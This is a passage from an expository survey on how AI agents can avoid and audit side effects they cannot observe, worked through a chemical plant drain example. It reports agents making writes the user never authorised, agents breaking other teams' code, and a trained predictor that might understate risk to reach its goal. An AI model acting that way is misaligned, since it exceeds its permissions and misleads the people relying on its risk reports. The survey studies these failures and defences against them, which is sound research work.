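| 0.9 | Haul | 1 | 0.1 | 200 |

The test is worth most to an undecided agent. At one load a week, an agent with q = 0.01 would need almost ten years to recover the fee, so it has little reason to buy the test even if its confidence is misplaced and the test would correct it. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) similarly reports that language-model agents need calibrated priors to judge well when exploring is worthwhile.

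An unreliable test can be worth much less. Suppose the dye never gives a false alarm but misses 20% of the drains that lead to the aquifer. Starting from q = 0.5, a clear result lowers q to 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.17, and the agent pours at an expected loss of 0.83. Averaged over both results, the expected loss per load is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.83 = 0.9. The test now saves 0.1 per load, so it takes 200 loads to break even. If the dye missed more than 25% of these drains, the test would be worthless, because q would stay above 0.2 even after a clear result and the agent would haul the load either way.

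A free test can't make a single decision maker worse off on average, because the agent can always ignore the result. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), which credits this point to Blackwell and Howard, examines whether language-model agents notice an exception that arises when looking itself has consequences. In one puzzle, a dance can go ahead only if someone loaded a dragon head onto a van, and a photo may show the head still on its stand. Under one rule, looking at the photo only gives the agent information, but under another, seeing the head on its stand blocks anyone from loading it, and looking cuts the probability of success from 100% to 30%. Drilling into the aquifer for a sample might also do harm if the borehole gave the solvent a new way down.

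### When the reward stays hidden

Reinforcement-learning researchers study a related choice in monitored MDPs, where every action earns a reward but the agent may not see it. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent can press a button to turn on monitoring, but gives up some reward to do so. The best policy is to walk to the rewarding cell with monitoring off, since the reward counts whether or not the agent sees it. Monitoring is worth the lost reward only while it might change where the agent goes.

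Some rewards stay hidden whatever the agent does. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that assumes the worst about these rewards. In the paper's example, one path leads to gold, another to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a treasure chest. The agent can never observe which of the two is on the third path, so it assumes a snake and takes the path to the gold.

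At the plant, this rule would favour hauling without needing a prior. But the agent must try an action enough times before it gives up on seeing the result, and here that means pouring. It could probably skip those trials if somebody told it in advance that no instrument covers the drain, since the algorithm can use such knowledge. The rule also doesn't help if hauling might do equally bad hidden harm elsewhere. A later section deals with worlds that no evidence can tell apart.

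### Language models and explicit beliefs

Language-model agents don't usually keep a belief in this form. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) points out that such an agent acts on a growing text record of what it has done and seen. Two records that justify the same belief can lead it to different actions because the wording differs. Chattopadhayay and Halder added a separate program that updates the belief by Bayes' rule and shows the language model only the resulting probabilities. This improved results in both of their test environments, but the program must be given a POMDP model of the environment.

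Some other agents write down only their best guess about the state, as *Agent-BRACE* (2026) notes. This handles unlikely harms badly. If the aquifer has a 10% chance of being contaminated, the best guess is that it's clean, so the calculation leaves out an expected loss of 5. *Agent-BRACE* instead keeps a list of claims in ordinary language, each with a degree of certainty.

If a person knows the hidden fact, the agent can ask them. In *Value of Information* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues have an agent ask the user a question when the expected benefit of the answer exceeds the effort it demands. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that an agent that never asks before acting makes errors on ambiguous requests at a steady rate. If it asks k well-chosen questions with m possible answers each, the probability of error falls to at most 1/mᵏ, so three yes-or-no questions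 reduce it to at most one in eight.

The plant manager can say how much the company cares about the aquifer, but doesn't know where the drain leads. A later section covers partially observable assistance games, in which the AI must infer both the state of the world and what the human wants.

### Learning from a penalty alone

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) develops the penalty method mentioned earlier, in which the agent does not have to sense the damage itself. In the paper's example, a robot dirties a rug while pushing a box across a room, and the robot's model does not represent dirt.

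The robot collects penalties for some combinations of state and action, trains a statistical model to predict them for the rest, and then makes a new plan. It treats its two goals lexicographically, meaning in strict order of priority like the letters of a word in a dictionary: the task comes first, and avoiding damage second. Taken literally, this would help only when two plans were equally good for the task. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore allow a slack δ, the largest loss of expected task reward that the user will accept to reduce damage. In each state the robot may choose any action a for which

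max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)δ

where Q₁ is the expected long-run task reward, the maximum runs over all available actions a′, and γ is the discount factor. The factor (1 − γ) keeps the discounted losses over the whole task from adding up to more than δ. Among the actions that pass, the robot chooses those with the lowest predicted penalty.

The algorithm finds the smallest slack that avoids all damage by solving the task twice, once normally and once with every damaging action disabled. If the best route takes 20 steps across the rug and 26 around it, the slack is 6, ignoring discounting. If there is no way around, no finite slack is enough, so the user has to choose a value. A user who would rather clean a rug than wait can also choose a smaller slack.

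The researchers tested several kinds of feedback in two simulations, the box-pushing room and a driving task where fast cars splashed pedestrians. Corrections, in which a person watches the robot and steps in when it does something unacceptable, needed the fewest examples. Asking about randomly chosen actions greatly reduced the damage after 500 questions. Demonstrations worked less reliably because the robot learned nothing about places the demonstrator never went.

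All of this depends on the robot's description of the state. When the researchers removed the floor type from it, the robot could no longer learn properly, because the same push was penalized on the rug but not on bare floor. In that case it may be easier to change the room. Given a list of 24 possible changes, such as covering or removing the rug, a simulated user had to watch at most five runs to find a change that prevented the damage without altering the robot's route. The plant could similarly cap its drain, but only if someone already suspected that the drain was a problem.

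The method also assumes that damage appears immediately, follows certain actions every time, and isn't critical to safety. Aquifer contamination violates all three assumptions. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) later let the robot choose where to ask for feedback and what kind to request, weighing the expected information against the person's effort. This matched or outperformed other ways of choosing questions in four simulated tasks. But the robot starts by assuming that none of its actions has side effects, and it relies on immediate, accurate feedback. At the plant, no feedback arrives for a year, so the agent would keep that starting assumption for its first 52 loads.

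Feedback about hidden effects can also help language-model agents. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do favours for each other, some of which break code that an absent team depends on. Penalising harmful favours made the agents safer, but partly because they helped each other less. An automatic check that used the absent team's tests to report downstream errors made them safer without reducing how often they helped. Harmful favours fell from 43.9% to 25.5% when the check listed the edited files, and to 20.7% when it identified the code responsible. The overall rate of favours rose from 77.5% to 82.5% and 87% respectively.

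Accurate feedback can still contain too little information. *The Observability Gap* (2026) describes people who judge a coding agent only by the pictures its programs produce. They can correctly report that a picture is wrong without knowing which part of the code or its execution caused the fault.

### Situations the agent cannot tell apart

Suppose a company trains a driving agent in a simulator that has no ambulances. On a real road, the agent's description of the scene is the same whether or not an ambulance is behind it, so it keeps driving in both cases. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) calls a state a blind spot if the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that the state covers. More practice in the simulator doesn't help, and on the road any fixed response would be wrong in one of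 the two cases. But the agent can learn to recognise states in which it should ask for help.

A single report of an unacceptable action proves that a state is a blind spot, but no number of good reports can rule this out. If 2% of the situations that the agent sees as the same state are dangerous, it still has a 13% chance of receiving 100 good reports in a row.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues first estimate how reliable the reports are, then train a classifier to predict blind spots in states that no report covers. This requires blind spots to correlate with features the agent has. For example, an agent with no concept of an ambulance might still learn to be careful around vehicles of a certain size and colour.

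In one test, the agent steers a bird between pipes. Flying high is dangerous near certain copper pipes, but the agent can't tell copper from steel. A simulated expert who can tell them apart either corrects the agent in flight or demonstrates how to fly. The agent then flies again, asking for help wherever it predicts a blind spot. These are the results with a lenient expert, who objects only to the worse mistakes:

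| How the agent decides when to ask | Reward | Share of decisions on which it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.66 | 100% |
| Never asks | −316.17 | 0% |
| Learns from corrections | −125.44 | 14% |
| Learns from demonstrations, treating every difference from the expert as a warning | −186.46 | 23% |
| Learns from demonstrations, after the expert reviews each difference | −373.46 | 5% |

The agent did worse with the reviewed demonstrations than if it had never asked for help. The expert had flown low from the start but, in the review, accepted the agent's different choices in those early states. The agent therefore didn't ask for help there and flew too high. Good demonstrators avoid danger, so their demonstrations contain little evidence about it.

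Corrections helped a lot but still left a large loss. They also require an expert who can see what the agent can't. Such experts exist for roads, but nobody can fill that role for the drain until somebody tests it.

### Effects on what people believe

Some hidden facts are about what others know or believe. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an epistemic side effect as a change in what some agent, human or machine, knows or believes that the acting agent's objective did not explicitly specify. For example, if somebody eats the cake in the fridge, its owner is left with the false belief that they can have it after dinner. Changing someone's password means they no longer know it. Even a true belief can do harm, as when a virtual assistant correctly tells Bob that the mall is open, and he goes there during a pandemic and gets infected.

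McIlraith (2023), in a talk also titled *Epistemic Side Effects*, argues that these effects may be more dangerous than physical ones because nobody can inspect a belief. At the plant, if a pour contaminates the aquifer, the manager will still believe it is clean. Klassen and colleagues count only true beliefs as knowledge, so the manager loses knowledge even though their belief hasn't changed.

In this model, a robot completes its task and then a human acts. The robot can see the whole state, but the human sees only part of it. When the robot finishes, it receives an extra reward for how well the human can now expect to do. An ordinary value function V(s) can't determine this reward because it depends only on the state, which the human can't fully see. The human's actions also depend on memory, so two people in identical kitchens will open different cupboards if they remember different things.

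The researchers therefore use V(h, s), the return the human can expect in state s after the history h of everything the human has observed and done. The history determines how the human will behave, and the state determines what will happen as a result. The robot's reward for its final step is

r′ = α₁ · r + γ · α₂ · E[V(h, s)]

where r is its ordinary reward, γ is the discount factor, and α₁ and α₂ set the weight of each part. Before the final step the reward is just α₁ · r. The expectation E averages over the value functions the human might have, since the robot may not know what the human wants. To prevent the robot from earning extra by improving the human's life unasked, a designer can cap the extra term at its value in the starting state.

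The experiments are set in a small simulated kitchen, with cooking utensils in a corner cupboard and dishes in a cupboard on the right. In experiments A to C, the robot needs the utensils and dishes to prepare a meal and must put them away before it leaves. The human can't watch the robot or see into closed cupboards, and expects everything to be in its usual place. The table gives the human's extra loss, where an ordinary step adds a loss of 1.

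| Experiment | Situation | Robot uses V(h, s) | Robot has no extra reward | Robot assumes the human sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The human wants dishes and will check both cupboards | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| B | The human wants utensils and will check both cupboards | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| C | The human wants dishes but will check only one cupboard | 0 | −∞ (never finishes) | 0 |
| D | A sign warns that the floor is wet | 0 | −10 | −10 |
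| E | A cupboard contains food that has expired | 0 | −8 | −8 |

Without the extra reward, the robot puts everything in the corner cupboard because that's quickest. The robot that assumes the human sees everything puts it all in the right-hand cupboard, where a human who knew it was there could get it in fewer steps. This does no harm in A and C, but only because the dishes belong there anyway. In B, the human looks for the utensils in the corner first and loses time. The robot that uses V(h, s) puts everything back where the human expects it, which leaves the robot itself 4 worse off.

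Assuming that the human sees everything leads to larger losses in D and E. In D, the robot assumes the human would notice the wet floor without the sign, so it walks over the sign and knocks it down. The human slips, for a loss of 10. In E, the robot assumes the human would know the food had expired, so it treats leaving the cupboard open as harmless. The human notices the food, spends 3 extra steps on it and gets sick, for a further loss of 5. The robot that uses V(h, s) accounts for what the human doesn't know, so it walks around the sign and closes the cupboard.

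The results show that the idea works in principle, but the researchers wrote the human's possible policies by hand. Real people forget things and fail to draw conclusions, and Klassen and colleagues list more realistic models of belief as an open problem. The method also never represents beliefs directly. It penalises a false belief only if the belief leads the human to do worse, so it would not penalise deception that never affects the human's reward.

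### Where the model comes from

The drain example began with two possible drains and the risk from each, but in practice somebody has to think of the harmful one. Language models might help, since they have learned from a lot of text about the world. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025) has a language model propose short programs that could describe how an environment works. This took less data than learning tables of probabilities from scratch and was more accurate than asking a language model directly.

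*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which the learner never sees the hidden states, even in training. It scores each proposed model by how well the model predicts the observations. This approach makes sense in Minesweeper, one of its test environments, because the number on a square depends on where the mines are. At the plant, however, a model with an aquifer and a model without one both predict an empty tank. Observations can't favour either model, so the choice between them would depend on the language model's initial guess about drains.

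### The cost of computing a plan

Even with a correct model, finding the best plan can be extremely hard. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) describes two obstacles. The first is the "curse of history": the best action may depend on everything that has happened so far. With two actions and two possible observations a week, a year has 4⁵², or about 2 × 10³¹, possible histories. The agent can replace the history with a belief, but the belief can also be very large, which is the "curse of dimensionality". At the plant the belief is a single number, q, but with 20 unknown yes-or-no facts it would be a list of about a million probabilities.

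Exact planning over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Good approximations are also hard to find in the worst case. According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), planning with no limit on the number of steps is undecidable even without observations, so no program can solve every case. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that no program can always get within a fixed distance of the best long-run average reward either.

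Considering several candidate models at once doesn't make this easier. In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) study plans that do as well as possible in the worst of several environments. They prove that for a range of POMDP types that are tractable with one environment, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete with several, which puts it among the hardest problems in PSPACE.

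Informative sensors make planning easier. Dobson and colleagues consider a decoder that guesses the hidden state from the latest observation and is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state. If ρ isn't too small, at least one recent guess was probably correct, so a planner needs only a compact summary of recent events. The exponent in their bound on the running time is proportional to 1/ρ. The guarantee is weakest for effects that nobody can observe, because the observation carries no information about them and the decoder can only guess at random. With 1,000 equally plausible conditions of the aquifer, ρ is 1/1,000, and the exponent is 1,000 times what it would be with a perfect sensor.

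Practical planners often consider only a sample of possible worlds. This makes many problems manageable, but a small sample can leave out a rare harm. If a harm has a 1% probability, a sample of 100 independently drawn worlds will omit it 37% of the time, and the planner will then act as if it were impossible.

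## Limiting the chance of harm before acting

An agent that sees only a 1% chance that the drain leads to the aquifer will keep pouring, even if the drain does lead there. People may never discover the mistake and learn from it. The 1% is also only a guess, so the aquifer's safety depends on the designer's prior. These are reasons for a more cautious approach, in which the agent refuses any action that is dangerous under at least one plausible model of the world, and pours only once it has good evidence that the drain is safe.

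### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealised agent of this kind with unlimited computing power. The agent considers a countable set of world-models, each of which predicts the next observation and reward from everything the agent has done and seen so far. Each model starts with a prior weight, and the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

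At every step, the agent ranks the models by weight and keeps them from the top down until they cover more than a fraction β of its belief. For each policy it could follow, it finds the kept model in which that policy would earn the least. It then chooses the policy with the best of these worst cases:

choose π to maximise min over ν in M_β of V(π, ν)

Here π is a policy, M_β is the set of kept models, and V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward from following π if model ν is true.

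Suppose the plant agent gives a weight of 99% to the sealed-pit model and 1% to the aquifer model, in which each pour has an expected loss of 5.

| Rule | Models kept | Loss from pouring | Loss from hauling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the models | Both | 0.05 | 1 | Pour |
| Worst case, β = 95% | Sealed pit only | 0 | 1 | Pour |
| Worst case, β = 99.5% | Both | 5 | 1 | Haul |

The decision changes at β = 99%, although the evidence is the same in every row. Once the agent keeps the aquifer model, it hauls regardless of the model's weight, whether that is 1% or 40%. At 1%, hauling costs 20 times the expected harm it avoids.

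### Deferring to a mentor

A pessimistic agent avoids anything new, so it could avoid harmless actions forever. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, a person or a trusted policy that can choose an action for it. To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It asks the mentor when the result is higher than its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or when its own worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible.

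The main safety result concerns an event E that has never happened. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) ÷ (c_E × w(μ))

the agent will never be the one to make E happen for the first time. The true world-model is μ, and w(μ) is its prior weight. To explain c_E, Cohen and Hutter imagine a copy of the true model that behaves identically until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. The copy's weight divided by the true model's weight is c_E.

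Until E happens, the copy and the true model predict the same observations, so no observation changes their relative probability. The copy will therefore probably stay among the kept models if β is close enough to 1. The copy assigns a value of zero to any action that causes E, so the agent chooses another action, or asks the mentor if every action has a worst-case value of zero.

β may have to be very close to 1. If the copy has a prior weight of 0.001, then β = 0.99999 gives a 99% guarantee, but β = 0.999 gives none. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that evidence raises the true model's weight. This also raises the copy's weight and can't change the ratio between them. If the copy starts with a thousandth of the true model's weight, a 99% guarantee will need a β of about 0.99999 however long the mentor demonstrates.

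The result is attractive for unobserved side effects because nobody has to describe E in advance or recognise it when it happens. But the true world must be among the agent's models, and people must trust the mentor not to cause E, because the theorem doesn't restrict what the mentor does. A program with set limits on time and memory must also be able to tell whether E is happening from the history of actions, observations and rewards.

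"The aquifer becomes contaminated" fails this last condition because the history can be the same whether or not it happens, but "someone pours a load down the old drain" meets it. If nobody has done that before, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first, which protects the aquifer even though nobody mentioned it. If the manager, acting as mentor, pours one load, the aquifer loses that protection. A second pour would still be a new event, but a model in which only the second pour is disastrous is more contrived and will usually have less weight, so the agent needs a higher β to keep considering it.

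### Bounding the risk under an unknown theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a guardrail, a program that blocks an agent's proposed action if the probability that it causes harm is above some limit C. The true probability depends on the true theory of the world, which nobody knows, so they look for an upper bound on that probability.

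The problem is like consulting a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but no one knows which. The highest estimate of harm on the committee can't be lower than the correct one, so an action is safe enough if it passes even the most worried member's test. A majority vote is less safe because it may overrule the member who correctly predicts harm.

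Real theories differ in plausibility, and among enough theories one will always predict disaster. The guardrail therefore ranks theories by their posterior weight, and keeps one only if it has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every theory above it. Let P* be the prior weight of the true theory. If α is below δ × P*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action,

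true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any kept theory

This holds even if nobody ever observes a harm, whereas the guarantees in a later section require observed losses. At the plant, the guardrail keeps the aquifer theory if α is at most 0.01. That theory gives a pour a 0.1 probability of contamination, so a guardrail with C = 0.05 blocks the pour. Averaging the two theories would give a probability of 0.001, which would allow the pour.

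Keeping the aquifer theory under consideration today is easier than meeting the theorem's conditions. If the theory is true and the designer wants 95% assurance, α has to be below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, so the guardrail must take into account every theory with a weight of at least one in 2,000. The designer also cannot check that α is small enough, because that depends on the prior weight of a theory nobody has identified.

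Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed source. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm under that theory, then uses the harm estimate from the theory with the highest product. With enough data, that estimate is at least the true probability of harm, because the true theory comes to outweigh the others. This requires the theories to predict different observations, but both theories of the drain predict an empty tank. Suppose a third theory, with a weight of 50%, gives each pour a 1% chance of harm. Its product is 0.005, against 0.001 for the aquifer theory, so the guardrail would report a risk of 1% even if the true risk were 10%.

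The guardrails were tested on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. A hidden rule determined how much each lever paid on average, which the agent learned about by pulling levers. If a payout was too high, the machine exploded and the game ended. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. Values in between did about as well as averaging over the theories. There were 1,024 possible rules, all equally likely at the start, so 95% assurance would require α below about 0.00005, which would leave the agent hardly able to do anything.

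Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't limit the total risk. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions with C = 0.1, since 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one. Similarly, 52 weekly pours with a 1% risk each would have a 41% chance of contaminating the aquifer at least once.

### An honest predictor

A guardrail also fails if the program that estimates the harm is misleading. An AI trained by rewarding results might learn to understate an action's risk because the action helps it achieve its goal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor that has no stake in what happens after it answers.

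Developers would train the predictor on statements that separate facts from claims. If the manager writes that the drain is sealed, the training data record only that the manager wrote this. Whether the drain is sealed is a separate, hidden variable whose probability the predictor has to estimate. The training target is the Bayesian posterior given a fixed set of data. Developers never reward or select a predictor for the effects of its answers, though it can still learn to predict those effects. So far the proposal is a set of requirements, without a finished method for converting data into statements that separate facts from claims.

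The guardrail estimates the probability of harm, p, if it releases an answer and if it withholds it. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), by a set amount or more. Going from a 1% to a 2% chance of harm raises the log-odds by 0.70, and going from 0.01% to 0.02% raises them by almost as much.

The central theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would cause too much additional risk even behind the guardrail:

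P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The paper groups randomly initialised predictors by their distance from the honest posterior and defines R_shell as the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C_bad is the most that training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies would have to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If it had a 1% chance of making each error independently, it would make all 10,000 with a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This figure is only illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. They argue that C_bad is small because training never rewards the predictor for bringing about an outcome. Nobody can compute either number directly, and experiments could show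 that R_shell is too large but not that it is small enough.

This argument gives little protection in the drain example. One mistaken estimate can let a pour through, and the paper explicitly leaves out honest mistakes caused by too little data. It also measures danger against the honest posterior, so if the data contain almost nothing about old drains, even an honest predictor may approve the pour.

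Small risks can also add up without any single answer triggering the guardrail. If 52 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05, and these effects were additive, the odds would rise about 13-fold. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the risk from the whole deployment as a separate condition to check, and suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers.

### The price of caution

All these guarantees assume that the true model is on the list. Cohen and Hutter say the list can include every world-model that a computer could in principle approximate. This makes the assumption fairly safe, but it also makes the agent impossible to run. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues allow theories of any length in ordinary language, mathematics and code. Their 2024 paper lists as an open problem how to get useful bounds from partial theories, such as a description of how one action could go wrong.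 If the true theory is missing, the weights can still settle on the theories that best predict the observations, even if none of them includes an aquifer.

Somebody must also decide what counts as harm. Cohen and Hutter avoid this by protecting every precedent of a certain complexity, good or bad. The two Bengio papers use a yes-or-no harm variable. The earlier one needs a source of information about harm, which it leaves to future work, and the later one lets the designers choose which event counts as harm. A predictor can consider several interpretations of the designers' description and act cautiously if one is violated.

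Records of harm can also mislead an agent. "Harm happened" and "someone recorded harm" fit the data equally well until a harm goes unrecorded, and after that the data favour the second interpretation, which is wrong. Suppose earlier operators poured seven loads down the drain, and the log marks each one as harmless because no complaint arrived. The aquifer model gives a harmless pour a probability of 0.9, so an agent that takes the log at face value will lower that model's weight from 1% to just under 0.5%, and β = 99.5% will no longer keep it. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues noted that a small enough α keeps both interpretations until the first failure, so an AI could avoid tampering with the records. This does not help with the drain, because it requires records that worked to begin with and the drain has never had a meter.

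A cautious agent may do nothing useful. Cohen and Hutter report that Gaskett found in 2003 that planning for the very worst outcome did more harm than good. They prove that their own agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. For example, if heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5 and the mentor flips a fair coin, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. But these results hold in the long run, with no limit on how long the agent takes to get there. Bengio and colleagues (2024) suggest that a mentor could also help a guardrail by demonstrating harmless actions, but they leave open how to bound the loss from false alarms.

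### When unforeseeable effects cancel out

A long list of models will also include some that predict disasters caused by hauling. For example, the lorry might delay a pedestrian who would otherwise have met her future husband, and a century later a different child might grow up to be a dictator. If every action leads to catastrophe in some model, a guardrail that counts all of these catastrophes will block every action. The agent can only act if it has a good reason to disregard some of them.

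Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. In 2000, James Lenman used it to argue against consequentialism, the view that an action's consequences determine whether it is right. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* summarise his argument that even minor actions can influence which people come to exist, so their consequences are vast and we can foresee only a tiny part of them.

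In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) agrees that the actual effects don't cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1, the total will typically be about 80 away from zero, far more than the value of a good deed worth 1. But the expected total is zero. For every story in which helping an old lady across the road leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and argues that it gives no reason to change a decision based on expected value. The Effective Altruism Forum post *consequentialism and cluelessness* also defends ordinary expected-value judgements, and adds that consequences nobody can see still matter in principle.

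Lenman objects that this reasoning needs a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities when the evidence favours neither side. The principle can contradict itself. If you know nothing about a book's colour, the probability of red is one half if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but one tenth if you divide them into ten colours. Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. Nobody has formulated the right restriction, but science and everyday life depend on some reasoning of this kind, and it clearly applies to exact mirror images.

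So the agent can ignore the story about the pedestrian, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to the drain. Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable if the choice changes its probability in a definite way, even if the effect remains very unlikely. Pouring makes contamination of this aquifer more likely, and there is no equally plausible story in which hauling does so.

A worst-case rule doesn't always cancel out mirror-image models. Suppose an ordinary model has a weight of 99%, and two mirror-image models have 0.5% each, one in which pouring starts a chain of accidents and one in which hauling does. With β = 99.2%, the agent keeps the ordinary model and only one of the other two. Cohen and Hutter break such ties arbitrarily, so the tie-break could determine which action looks catastrophic.

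Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons on both sides that differ in kind, and nobody knows how to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this makes the future better and that it makes it worse. The arguments aren't symmetric, so giving them equal weight would be unjustified. Hauling might create a similar problem if the waste site could leak into a river and geologists disagreed about which risk was worse.

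One response is to use a set of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose every value from 0.01 to 0.5 is reasonable for q, the probability that the drain leads to the aquifer. That range includes the break-even point of 0.2, so some of the values favour pouring and others favour hauling. Greaves considers three rules for such cases:

- A liberal rule allows an action unless some alternative is better under every probability in the set, so it allows both pouring and hauling.
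- A restrictive rule forbids an action if some alternative is better under any of them, so it forbids both.
- A third rule makes it indeterminate which action is permissible. Greaves thinks this best captures how uncomfortable such decisions feel.

Choosing the option with the best worst case does give an answer, which is to haul and lose 1 rather than risk losing 2.5. But that answer depends on which probabilities count as reasonable, just as the earlier decision depended on β.

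Philosophers also disagree about where simple cluelessness ends. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. Greaves is unsure how much even complex cluelessness should trouble us, since people face the same difficulty when choosing a career or setting taxes, and most manage to decide anyway.

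## Checking afterwards with logs, comparisons and outside auditors

An impact penalty, a belief about hidden facts and a guardrail all rely on a model of the world that exists before the agent acts. If nobody has put an aquifer in that model, any of them may fail to stop the pour. An audit examines the agent's actions after the fact or from outside, and the auditor can bring a different model. Someone who visits the plant after three months might read the log of pours, wonder where such an old drain goes, and find the answer on the original building plans. The manager could have checked those plans at any time but never thought to do so.

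Auditing can help because a side effect is unobserved only by particular people at a particular time. A year after the first pour, someone can take a reading from the well that nobody could have taken on the day. An auditor may have access to documents that the manager never opened. The manager may have read a log only to check that the tank was empty, and someone who wants to know what else the agent changed may notice other things in it.

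An early audit limits the harm but can't undo it. The expected harm is 260 if the audit waits for the well, and 65 if an auditor traces the drain after 13 weeks. Only a check before the first pour would have prevented all the harm.

### Comparing the world before and after

The simplest audit compares the world before and after the agent acts. Suppose the plant tests the well before the agent starts and again a year later, and the solvent has risen from 2 to 9 micrograms per litre. The agent may not be responsible for the whole rise, since a neighbour's leak could have added to it. If the solvent in a second well, which the drain can't reach, rose from 2 to 5 micrograms per litre over the same year, then other causes probably account for about 3 micrograms of the rise in the first well and the drain for about 4. This assumes that both wells would have changed by the same amount if nothing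 had come from the drain.

Impact penalties also depend on what would have happened anyway. The agent has to predict this, whereas an auditor can sometimes measure it, but only if somebody tested the water at the start. Without that first test, an auditor who gets a reading of 9 knows that there is solvent in the well but very little about how it got there.

The comparison is much easier in software. A researcher can copy an entire simulated office, let an agent work in it alone, and list everything that differs afterwards. The benchmark Agent-Diff applies a closed-world check to such a list. Each task specifies which changes should happen, and any other change counts against the agent. If an agent moved a meeting to Tuesday but also deleted the rest of the series, an ordinary test that checked only whether the meeting had moved would pass it. The closed-world check would fail it, even if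 nobody had anticipated the deletion.

Comparing two snapshots can still miss things that happened in between. If an agent creates a meeting by mistake and then deletes it, the calendar looks the same before and after, but 40 people may have received an invitation and a cancellation. A log of the agent's actions would include both steps. But the log may leave out changes the agent triggered indirectly, such as when it renames a folder and an automatic rule then archives it. Comparing snapshots would show that the folder had been archived.

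### Writes that nobody authorised

*Task Success Is Not Enough* works from the log. Its benchmark, SABENCH, identifies the writes (actions that change something) that go beyond the user's permission:

unauthorised writes = writes made − (writes the user authorised + routine bookkeeping)

The minus sign means removing one set from another. Suppose a user asks an agent to move the April 22 review to 11 am. The agent moves it, but it also sends new invitations to outside partners and comments on a related ticket. The user authorised only the move, so the other two writes are unauthorised.

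A program does all the scoring, without a language model, so anyone with the same log will get the same verdict. It extracts the writes from the log and replays them in order on a copy of the starting state to check whether the agent met the goal. Separately, it compares each write with the authorised set.

SABENCH has 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with one of four kinds of trap. Eleven models attempted every task once, for a total of 2,211 runs.

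| Trap | Request | Unauthorised write | Runs with an unauthorised write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, when two emails match | Forwarding one of them without asking | 38.8% |
| Overreach | Reply to a customer about an outage | Also commenting on the linked internal ticket | 11.0% |
| Wrong target | Reply to the latest request for a packet | Replying to an older or similar-looking email | 7.8% |
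| Cascade | Move a meeting that includes outside partners | Sending the partners invitations nobody asked for | 6.5% |

Overall, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised write. Among runs that met the goal the figure was 12.8%, but this overstates how often an agent completes its task and also makes an unauthorised write. In the 45 ambiguous tasks, the agent is supposed to ask which email the user meant, so there is no goal to reach, and the program counts the goal as met whatever the agent does. These tasks account for about three quarters of the "successful" runs with unauthorised writes. Without them, the figure is 4.1%.

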